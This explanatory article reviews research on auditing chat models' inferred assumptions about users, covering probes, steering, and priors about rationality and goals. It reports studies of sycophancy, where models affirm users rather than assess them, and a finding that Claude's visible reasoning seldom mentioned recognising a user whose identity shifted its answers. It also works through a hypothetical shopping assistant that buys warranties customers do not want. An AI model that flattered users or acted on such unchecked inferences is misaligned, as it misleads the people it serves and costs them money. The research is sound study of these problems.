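Comparing reward models requires at least two, but an auditor with access to the internals of a single chat model can look for assumptions about the user in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message. When a user asks "did I do something wrong?", the activations may indicate that the user wants comfort or that they want a verdict, and the reply may depend on which.

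*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such assumptions explain sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to affirm users instead of assessing what they say. The paper uses "assumption" as shorthand for information about the user that shapes a reply, and doesn't claim that models hold beliefs as people do.

### Probes and steering

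A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the model to predict some property of the text:

predicted score = v · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, v holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and adjust v and b until the predictions match the labels on a set of example texts.

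The weights also define a direction in which the activations can move. Steering pushes the activations in that direction while the model writes its reply:

steered h = h + α × v

A positive α should strengthen the property and a negative α should weaken it.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with values 2 and 1, and a probe with weights 0.3 and −0.1 and a constant of 0.2. The probe's score is 0.7. Steering adds α times the probe's weights, v, to the activations. With α at 1, the activations become 2.3 and 0.9, and the score rises to 0.8. The score always rises by α × (v · v), even if these activations have no effect on the rest of the model, so evidence that the property matters has to come from the model's replies rather than from a higher probe score.

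### What the models stated about users

Before training any probes, Cheng and colleagues prompted the models to state their assumptions about the user. In the open-ended version, a model had to list its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, and then reply. When one user wrote that a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 0.5 to the user being hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 to being confused and wanting an explanation, and 0.2 to being angry and wanting empathy.

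The researchers collected such answers for 500 prompts from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets covered personal problems, including posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For these three, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase and appeared in 12% to 16% of the answers. GPT-4o used it in 28% of its answers about the Reddit posts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 27%.

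The word "validation" sometimes had only a small lead over other phrases. On one dataset of advice questions, "long term" was only a percentage point behind. The contrast with ordinary chats is more informative, since "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions about personal problems but only 2% of those about ordinary chats.

The models' descriptions of users seemed plausible to people, but there was weaker evidence that people agreed with how the models ranked them. Annotators saw the descriptions a model ranked first, fifth and tenth most likely for a user, and chose the best. They chose the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

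In the structured version, the models scored each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Five came from a psychological classification of the support people seek, and the researchers added four that they thought might affect sycophancy. The table gives the average scores:

| Assumption about the user | Predicted effect on sycophancy | r/AmITheAsshole posts | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | More | 0.67 | 0.08 |
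| Seeks companionship | More | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Seeks to belong to a group | More | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Seeks validation | More | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Is right | More | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Seeks information and guidance | Less | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Seeks practical help | Less | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Seeks objectivity | Less | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On the Reddit posts, the score for seeking information was slightly higher than the score for seeking validation, so the models assumed that these users wanted both. The score for being right is also notable, because Cheng and colleagues had chosen only posts whose writers were in the wrong.

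Asking a model for its assumptions can change what the auditor is trying to measure. When the models scored the user before replying, their replies were as sycophantic as usual or more so. An auditor who wants to know how a model normally behaves should therefore collect its ordinary replies separately.

### Sixty-three probes

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the nine assumptions in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the structured scores from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B as labels, and for the 8B model they also used its own scores. With one probe per assumption for each set of labels, the 70B model required 27 probes and the 8B model 36, for a total of 63.

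The researchers averaged the activations over each prompt, trained the probes on 8,000 prompts, and used 2,000 more to choose the best layer. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the scores for the 70B model (a mean R² of 0.64) and 50% for the 8B model. Even for the 70B model, the typical error is still 60% as large as the spread of the scores. Probes for emotional support did much better, with mean R² values of 0.91 and 0.77. Those for user rightness and objectivity did worst.

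The researchers also tested how well the probes separated prompts with scores above 0.7 from those with scores below 0.3. Average performance (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 for the 70B model and from 0.72 to 0.81 for the 8B model, depending on which model had supplied the labels. The 8B model's results were worst with its own labels and best with Llama-70B's. Cheng and colleagues think the 8B model's stated scores were too poor to be useful, even for reading its own activations.

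As a check, they made two copies of each of 300 test prompts, adding a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to one and "Assume the user is not seeking emotional support" to the other. The scores differed significantly in the expected direction for all but two probes. Both sentences mention emotional support, so a probe that only detected the topic should have scored the two copies about the same. But the check uses explicit statements about the user, which ordinary conversations seldom contain.

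### Steering the replies

If the probes had found assumptions that the models use, steering along their directions should change how sycophantic the replies are. Cheng and colleagues used values of α from −4 to 4, and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy:

| Steering towards | Emotional validation | Indirect, hedged advice | Accepting the user's framing |
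|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions predicted to increase sycophancy | Rises | Rises | No clear effect |
| Seeking information or practical help | Falls | No significant effect | Falls slightly |
| Seeking objectivity | No significant effect | Rises | No significant effect |

Contrary to the prediction, steering towards an objectivity-seeking user made the advice less direct (last row). The researchers suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated, and therefore blunter. If so, the direction may reflect the style of the reply more than what the user wants.

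Many of the rank correlations between steering strength and sycophancy were close to 1, so sycophancy rose at nearly every step, though not necessarily by much. Results varied between assumptions. Steering towards emotional support increased emotional validation with all seven probes for that assumption, but steering towards "the user is right" increased it significantly with only two of seven.

Steering had little effect on factual sycophancy, where a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a trivia question, or on responses to questions that contained false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering can't supply knowledge a model lacks. Where objectivity-seeking did have an effect, it was again in the wrong direction, increasing factual sycophancy and reducing corrections of false beliefs about cancer.

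The quality of the steered replies, as scored by a reward model, fell by at most about 10%. Steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself could reduce sycophancy by similar amounts, but quality fell by more than 50% in the worst case. The researchers take this as a sign that the question leads the model to make assumptions about the user, which then lead to the sycophantic reply. Another possible explanation is that the sycophancy probes picked up more features that the model needs to write well.

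### What people expect from a person and from an AI

A model that assumes people want reassurance is mistaken only if they want something else. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers about 48 pairs of questions. Each pair covered one situation, with one question worded to seek validation ("This headache is probably nothing, right?") and the other worded to seek information (such as which symptoms would be worrying). They also used 50 posts from r/AmITheAsshole.

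One group of participants judged what kind of support the asker was seeking, with no mention of AI. Another imagined putting the question to an AI system and chose the kind of support they would expect. The options were information, esteem support such as reassurance, and emotional support such as empathy. The table shows how often people chose either of the last two:

| Questions | Put to a person | Put to an AI |
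|---|---|---|
| Worded to seek validation | 94% | 58% |
| r/AmITheAsshole posts | 68% | 54% |
| Worded to seek information | 20% | 23% |

The models' assumptions were closer to the first column. Their average validation-seeking scores were above 0.72 for both the validation-seeking questions and the Reddit posts. Because a score isn't a percentage of people, the researchers also counted how often a model's average score for the sycophancy-increasing assumptions was higher than its average for the others. This count gave the same result.

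A prior of 94% means odds of about 16 to 1 that an asker wants support, and a prior of 58% means odds of about 1.4 to 1. A system that applied the 94% prior to people who ask an AI would need evidence about 11 times stronger to conclude that someone wanted information than it would with the 58% prior. For the Reddit posts, the factor is only 1.8. More than half the answers in the AI condition still chose esteem or emotional support, so a model that had to guess would usually be right to guess support, but it would be too confident in that guess.

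The two groups also answered different questions. One group was asked "What kind of support is the asker primarily seeking?", which concerns what a person wants. The other was asked "What kind of support would you primarily expect?", which concerns what an AI is likely to provide. Someone who wants comfort may not expect it from a machine, and Cheng and colleagues accept that expectations may differ from preferences. A further experiment partly addresses this objection. Both groups inferred the writer's intent, and the only difference was whether the text was described as a "message" or a "user message to an AI". Participants again judged that people writing to an AI wanted more information and practical help.

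### Changing what a model has read about users

Cheng and colleagues think that models overestimate how much users need reassurance because they learned from conversations between people, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the training data. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what a model had read about its users, though for a different purpose.

One study fine-tuned copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on four sets of made-up articles, reports and forum threads. The sets described the same 1,625 uses of AI but gave users different main motives. In one set, for example, researchers used AI to make findings accessible to others, while in another they used it to mislead funders. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The models' beliefs shifted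 even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for the new assumptions in the activations. They fitted a probe to the original Qwen model's activations on true and false statements about cities and translations, with no labels about users, then applied it to statements about why people use AI. In each trained copy, the probe scored the claims from that copy's training documents as more true than the rival claims.

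One of their results complicates the link between assumptions and sycophancy. The copy trained on exploitative users was the least sycophantic of the models on all three measures, even though it gave higher scores for validation-seeking and lower ones for objectivity-seeking, which on Cheng and colleagues' account should have made it more sycophantic. Its open-ended descriptions suggest why, since 36% of them mentioned manipulation, deception or something similar, compared with 8% or less for the other models. A model may respond with sympathy to a validation-seeking user it takes to be anxious and with suspicion to one it takes to be manipulative, so an auditor who looked only at the validation score could predict the wrong reply.

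### From dashboards to decoders

Earlier work mostly examined who users are, not what they want. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues designed a dashboard that lets people see and change a chatbot's assumptions about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes on synthetic conversations written around stereotypes of each kind of user, and used the probes' directions to steer the chatbot. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar directions in several open-weight chatbots.

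In a talk on the dashboard, Viegas (2024) reported 97% accuracy for a socioeconomic probe but asked whether it captured a fact about the user or only about the user's words. "I own a Rolls-Royce" makes the probe predict a wealthy user. A tester could help distinguish the two by checking what the probe predicts for "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce", which has the same association with wealth but is little evidence that the user is wealthy.

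*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes can depend heavily on explicit cues. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a user's attributes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Training on natural conversations instead raised the second score to 0.70.

Labels are another difficulty, because the model can be wrong about a user, so a probe trained to predict users' real gender may learn something different from what the model has inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce used what they call revealed beliefs. They continued a conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute, and had another model judge what the first model had assumed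 in its reply. For example, a chatbot that answers "where can I renew my driver's license?" with an address in Tokyo has assumed the user lives in Japan.

Choi and colleagues then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that takes in activations and answers written questions about them, such as what nationality the model has inferred. On real conversations, the decoder's answers for Llama-3.1-8B matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time.

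With the 70B model, the decoder matched the user's actual gender only 47% of the time, and asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the format. All three figures are poor for an attribute with two common values, but they suggest that direct questions can become less useful as models grow more capable.

When testing for revealed beliefs, the follow-up question can also create the assumption it is meant to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two questions that worked for gender with the 8B model, and none for the 70B model or for the other attributes. Goals would probably be even harder to test, since few questions have an answer that depends on a single goal.

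### Readable but not used

Activations can contain information that the model never uses. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy even when the model doesn't need that property for its task.

Choi and colleagues' decoders show the difference between reading an attribute from a model's activations and finding the information the model uses. One decoder took activations from a single middle layer and another took them from every layer, and both read the user's attributes well. The researchers then changed the activations until each decoder's output switched to a different attribute, such as from Switzerland to Lebanon. The model's behaviour changed much less with the single-layer decoder than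 with the all-layer one.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features and compared the features a probe used with those that affected the model's output. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe used. Many of the probe's features therefore correlated with the behaviour without causing it.

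A model may also use information that a probe can't easily recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the models' answers, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily recover the count, but swapping the activations had no effect.

Cheng and colleagues' probes learned to predict Gemini's scores from Llama's activations, but both the scores and the activations come entirely from the same message. If a probe succeeds, that shows Llama's activations contain enough information about the message to reproduce Gemini's judgement, but Llama might not make that judgement itself.

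As a simple baseline, the auditor could train the same kind of probe on word counts from the message and see how much the activations add. A text-only baseline would help with decoders too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, a decoder's descriptions contained nothing that couldn't be inferred from the original text.

The probe may also learn the labels while using little information from the model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. In one later comparison, accuracy was similar on the real task (97.5%) and the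 arbitrary one (91.9%), but the real labels took far less information to encode (85 kilobits against 470).

### Stated assumptions and steering

Labels taken from a model's own answers may not reflect what shapes its replies. Models' direct answers about values are unstable across wordings, and their reasoning can leave out an influence completely. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, told Claude models who the user was and gave them tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 percentage points on average. Across the main experiment, the models' reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials, though the researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning. A direct question might have revealed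 more, since Claude could often describe famous users when asked.

Steering is better evidence than reading because it changes the model's behaviour, but it may do so without changing the assumption. The direction for emotional support could partly be a direction for warm language. Steering along it would then make replies warmer, and a judge would rate them as more validating, even though the model's assumptions about the user had not changed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture correlated features of language, or that some unidentified factor may cause both the stated assumption and the sycophancy.

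They also asked the steered models for their assumptions again. If steering had changed the assumption, the stated scores should have moved with α. The scores moved as expected for 17 of 27 probes on the 70B model and 15 of 36 on the 8B model. Either the stated scores are unreliable or many of the directions changed the replies through something other than the assumption, and the experiment can't show which.

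Holmov and colleagues measured a similar problem after compressing Llama-3.1-8B's activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a second copy of the model that received only those numbers would give the same answers about the user. Steering with these numbers changed the model's stated belief about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random push. But on average it also changed 37% of answers about attributes the researchers meant to leave alone.

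They also found that changing the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused a harmful request, even when the request stayed the same. With that much spillover between attributes, an auditor would want to check that the change in intent caused this effect, rather than a change in another attribute such as the user's inferred style of interaction.

A more demanding test for goals would use a choice that doesn't depend on tone. After steering towards emotional support, the auditor could ask the model whether this user would rather receive a list of clinics or the number of a support group. The prediction should change if the steering works by changing the model's assumption about what the user wants. If only the wording of the replies changes, the direction probably represents style. Nobody appears to have run this test on Cheng and colleagues' probes.

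Even a probe that passed would detect only what it was trained to detect, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists among the standard objections to probing. The nine dimensions that Cheng and colleagues chose didn't include manipulation. The open-ended descriptions revealed it in Kumar and colleagues' model because nobody had to name it in advance, so an auditor could use such descriptions to decide which probes to train next.

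## Comparing the prior with real people

After measuring a prior, an auditor still has to check whether it matches the people the system will serve. Cheng and colleagues made one such comparison when they asked crowdworkers what they expect from an AI. Other researchers have compared models' assumptions with how rationally people choose and how much users differ, and some doubt that people always have a goal to infer.

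### Predicting which gamble people choose

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses people's recorded choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. Under a classic theory of rational choice, people should choose the gamble with the highest expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

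The researchers asked five language models to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 of these problems. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step:

| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
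| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

Most participants chose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of the problems, but GPT-4o predicted that choice in about 97%. These error figures from the paper suggest what the last column means in practice.

The models gave the same answer each time they saw a problem, which is not a mistake in itself, because a gamble that 60% of people choose is the best guess for any one of them. But a good forecaster would have named the other gamble in the quarter of problems where most people preferred it. Asking the models for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble only slightly lowered the correlation between their answers and expected value.

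Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.28 and its correlation with people's choices to 0.48. GPT-4-Turbo's answers in this condition sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. An auditor should therefore test a model with the same reasoning setting the deployed system will use. In a further test, GPT-4o's predictions of monkeys' choices were closer to what people did.

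Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn this assumption from books and articles whose editors have removed the writers' mistakes, but they didn't test this. A problem that states every payoff and probability also encourages arithmetic, so the error may be smaller in ordinary conversation, where people rarely give the odds.

### What people infer from someone's choice

The same researchers also tested the reverse inference, from a choice to a preference. They used 47 choices from a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, taking candy X instead of A and B together suggests a stronger liking than taking X when it is the only option. The language models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers built a ranking from the models' answers.

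GPT-4o's ranking of the candy choices correlated at 0.97 with people's, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candies. People's candy ranking also correlated at 0.98 with a Bayesian calculation that assumes the Boltzmann rule. People interpret each other's choices as if they were made rationally, though people don't choose very rationally. GPT-4o interprets choices in much the same way.

This agreement makes the error harder to catch. A reviewer would probably find GPT-4o's inferences sensible, because the reviewer makes the same assumption. The experiment didn't record what the choosers really liked, so it can't show whether either ranking was right. A ranking also gives little information about how strongly the model weighs each choice as evidence, which depends on β.

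The researchers didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so they can't say whether GPT-4o overestimates rationality more than people do. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people underestimated how much risk affects others.

### Three warranties

This assumption can distort an inferred goal. For example, a shop might sell a $30 warranty on a phone with a 5% chance of needing a $400 repair. The expected repair bill is $20, so the warranty costs $10 more than it saves on average.

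Suppose a shopping assistant assigns a prior weight of 0.8 to the goal "spend as little as possible" and 0.2 to "avoid hassle." For customers who want to avoid hassle, a warranty is worth $10 more than it costs. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 0.3 per dollar, the assistant predicts that 5% of thrifty customers and 95% of hassle-avoiders will buy it.

Real people tend to avoid risk when they face a small chance of a loss, as Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979. Suppose that half of the thrifty customers therefore buy every warranty they are offered:

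| Thrifty customers who buy | Weight on "avoid hassle" after one warranty | After three warranties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% each time (the assistant's assumption) | 0.83 | Above 0.999 |
| The same half every time | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The assistant becomes almost certain of a preference that the customer probably doesn't have. If it then starts buying warranties on the customer's behalf, each one costs a thrifty customer $10 on average. More data makes the assistant's error worse, because the Boltzmann rule treats mistakes in separate purchases as independent, while these customers make the same mistake every time. Lowering β would make the assistant become certain more slowly but wouldn't correct the error.

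### What newer models do

The models in the gambling experiment are now several generations old. Much of the later work examines what models choose for themselves, which may differ from what they predict people will choose.

Newer results on gambles are mixed. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning moved models towards maximising expected value. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, though it strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found human-like effects of wording in models' choices, with large differences between contexts such as military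 and career decisions.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Each question could include a cue that makes people think of a purchase as a treat or as a routine errand. Every model chose the expensive product more often after a treat cue, as people do.

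The researchers were testing a theory that a treat cue makes people care less about price and more about quality. They could measure this in ten of the models by varying the price and quality of the expensive product. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, close to the 25% expected by chance if each change were independent and equally likely to go either way. So a model can shift its choices in the same direction as people without weighing price and quality as they do. An auditor who checked only the choices would miss this mismatch, and neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably fixed it.

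A model can also infer a preference that a choice doesn't imply. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o was told that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and in every query it inferred that they preferred Tenits as a currency, though they may have chosen the Tenits only because there were more of them.

Developers can reduce these errors where they have data on real choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a model on people's choices between gambles, and the model's predictions of people improved. Expected value and risk aversion each made up roughly a third of its explanations. None of these studies repeats the original prediction test on the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the error today is unknown.

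### Writing the inference out

Instead of letting a language model jump from behaviour to goal, a developer can have it supply the parts of Bayes' rule and do the calculation separately. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built such a system with GPT-4o:

1. The model lists possible preferences, and each gets a prior weight.
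2. For each preference, the model estimates how likely a person who has it would be to take each available action.
3. The person acts, and ordinary code updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

In the first test, a simulated diner sees that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks past it and a Mexican one until a Japanese restaurant comes into view. The Japanese restaurant is closed, so the diner turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

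This explanation started with a probability of 5% because the 20 possible preferences had equal prior weights. The combined system raised it to 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the answer directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the combined system lowered the explanation's probability to 0.3%.

The test used a scripted diner, so it doesn't show that the system can infer what real people want. The system helps auditors because its prior and likelihoods are numbers they can read. GPT-4o still supplies the likelihoods, which may overstate how rational people are. But in the warranty example, an auditor could find the 5%, compare it with sales records, and replace it.

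### Testing a learned prior on new tasks

Early work on meta-learned priors did compare them with tasks left out of training, though the tasks belonged to simulated machines instead of people. Xu and colleagues used simulated houses in which a machine had to infer an errand from five demonstrations. Some errands meant going to a place or an object, and harder ones meant picking up an object and carrying it somewhere else. The table shows how often the inferred reward led to success on new errands:

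| Starting point | Carrying, familiar houses | Going, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Learned prior | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Learned prior, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

The learned prior helped most with carrying. The paper reports combined success rates for this prior of 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones, which are too high to be consistent with these figures. Given the mix of errands implied by the other rows, the combined rates would be about 72% and 80%, compared with 65.4% and 76.5% for random parameters.

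Xu and colleagues also tried starting parameters that fitted the training errands as well as possible on average, before any adaptation. These did worse than random parameters, with 60.8% and 73.3%. In another simulated world, learning that started from random parameters caught up with the learned prior after about 20 demonstrations.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents PEMIRL, a system that learns from a mixture of demonstrations that aren't labelled by task. After this training, it needs only one new demonstration to select a reward function. It summarises the demonstration as a short list of numbers that represents the task, then uses these numbers to make the selection.

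In one test, PEMIRL saw a route around a barrier to a new target in a maze. The researchers then moved the barrier to the other side, so that copying the route would fail. An agent trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while the rival methods scored about −29. PEMIRL's own policy did equally badly without retraining. PEMIRL had therefore inferred where the demonstrator was going as well as how it moved.

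Both papers assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. A new house contains the same two kinds of errand, and a new target is another point in the same maze. These tests can't show what happens when someone has a kind of goal that wasn't in the training tasks.

### Users the average can hide

For real users, the clearest results come from Cai and colleagues' system for personalising language models, which they call Meta Reward Modeling. It scores a response y to a prompt x as

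r(x, y) = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + w₂ × φ₂(x, y)

All users share the base functions φ₁ and φ₂, and each user's own weights, w₁ and w₂, start from the learned values.

To stop the majority from dominating training, the system multiplies each user's loss L by

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(L − τ) ÷ γ))

The threshold τ is set so that half of the users in each batch count as hard to learn, and γ controls how sharply the weighting changes around τ. With γ at 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above τ gets a factor of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below τ gets 0.27.

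One test of this used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,287 people chose between chatbot responses. Half of the users were left out of training, and the best version of the system predicted their choices 65.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a single model that treated everyone alike. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%.

The same average could describe very different situations. An average accuracy of 65% could mean that the system is right 65% of the time for everyone, or that it is right 70% of the time for nine users in ten and 20% of the time for the rest. For that last group, the system would usually pick the response they dislike.

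Cai and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy for the worst-served users. The first three rows below are their results for a slightly weaker version of the system, on users who took no part in training. The last row is a calculation of what luck alone would produce if the system were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had ten test comparisons:

| Version | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
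|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| No extra weight on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| Luck alone | 65% | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52.8% |

The system appears to do worse than a coin toss for the worst-served tenth of users, but these may mostly be people whose few test questions happened to go badly. The last row is almost the same as the first, and ten comparisons per user is plausible because users averaged six conversations, half of which went to testing. Some of these users may still have goals that the prior doesn't fit, but these figures don't show which ones.

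Giving extra weight to hard users raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by only 0.7 percentage points, less than the typical variation between random user splits. Counting only a tenth of each batch as hard, instead of half, gave worse results for the worst-served tenth and fifth. Noise may explain this too. With so few comparisons per user, noise can produce a high loss, and the extra weight then pushes the system to fit that noise.

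An auditor can reduce this problem by using one set of comparisons to find the worst-served users and another to score them. If accuracy for those users rises to about 65% on the second set, their low scores on the first were probably due to chance. This takes more data per person than PRISM has. The Reddit dataset has about 3,750 comparisons per person but only 40 people, so the worst-served tenth of the users left out of training is only two people.

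### What two base functions cannot express

This system cannot learn some preferences, however much data a user provides. Doubling both of a user's weights doesn't change which response scores higher, so only the direction of the weights matters. With two base functions, users can therefore differ along only one dimension.

Suppose φ₁ measures warmth and φ₂ measures detail. Two answers are equally warm and detailed, but only one cites its sources. They get the same score for every w₁ and w₂. Even if a user picks the answer with sources a hundred times in a row, the system can't learn to prefer it, just as no evidence can raise the probability of a goal that starts with a prior of zero.

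Using more than two base functions made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Two may be enough for these users, or six conversations may reveal too little about a person for more to help. The base functions take as input each response's internal representations from an existing reward model built on Llama 3.1. They can't use any information that model fails to represent, and its inherited preferences may carry over to them.

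To look for such gaps, an auditor could write pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as sources, and train the system on simulated users who care only about that feature. If accuracy stays near 50% as the number of examples increases, the base functions probably can't express the preference.

### Goals that are not yet formed

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a user's preferences stay the same while it adapts. In *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) question the more basic assumption that the user has a settled goal at all.

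They argue that people often consult an AI before they have worked out what they want, and give three reasons. People prefer quick action to planning, so they type a request and revise it after seeing the response. They also don't know all the ways an AI could help, so they stick to familiar requests. And much of what people want is hard to put into words until they see some possibilities. For example, a university applicant may ask for a draft of a personal statement before deciding what story to tell.

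If the system treats that request as a complete goal, Jo and colleagues expect three kinds of failure. The system may do the work too early, so the applicant has to repair a draft they never really wanted. It may satisfy the person now but leave them worse off later, as when someone with burnout gets productivity tips. Or the applicant may anchor on the first draft and edit it instead of considering a different story.

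Anchoring is the most serious problem for an audit. Suppose a system guesses that an applicant wants to write about sport and drafts a statement on that theme. The applicant accepts the theme and improves the wording. The system's records now show a correct guess, but the applicant might have accepted a draft about music just as readily. The prior would look accurate when compared with this person's later choices because the system helped produce them.

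One reply is that unformed goals are only a harder case of uncertainty. Much of the research on clarifying questions is based on this view, that the user's intent may be incomplete but the system can find it out by asking. A person who has no theme for a statement may still have settled higher-level goals, such as getting a place and sounding like themselves. A prior could cover those goals and include "hasn't decided yet" as a possibility. Offering three short outlines may then be better than writing a full draft.

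Jo and colleagues' examples partly support this reply. They describe the person with burnout as having an underlying need that the productivity tips don't address, so a system has something to infer. Their proposals also resemble what a good Bayesian assistant might do. The system would choose among suggesting other kinds of help, asking for missing information, helping the person work out a goal, and simply answering.

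The reply is weaker when the help determines which goal the person forms. If an applicant would have settled on sport after reading one draft and on music after reading another, and been equally happy with both, they had no preferred theme beforehand for a prior to match. How often this happens is unknown. Jo and colleagues support their argument with earlier behavioural research, and their own test qualitatively examined two existing methods in a few scenarios.

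An auditor could measure how much a system's first suggestion changes what users want by showing randomly chosen groups of users different first suggestions and comparing what they want at the end. If the groups end up wanting very different things, the system's apparent accuracy partly reflects its own influence. Jo and colleagues propose a related measure, how closely a person's final work resembles the AI's first suggestion.

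Simulated users would be cheaper than real people, but Jo and colleagues recommend them mainly for controlled comparisons, with real people as the standard. The gambling experiment is another reason for caution, because GPT-4o's choices correlated at 0.90 with expected value when it reasoned step by step and chose as if it were a participant. A simulated applicant with the same bias toward rational choice might know what it wanted from the start.
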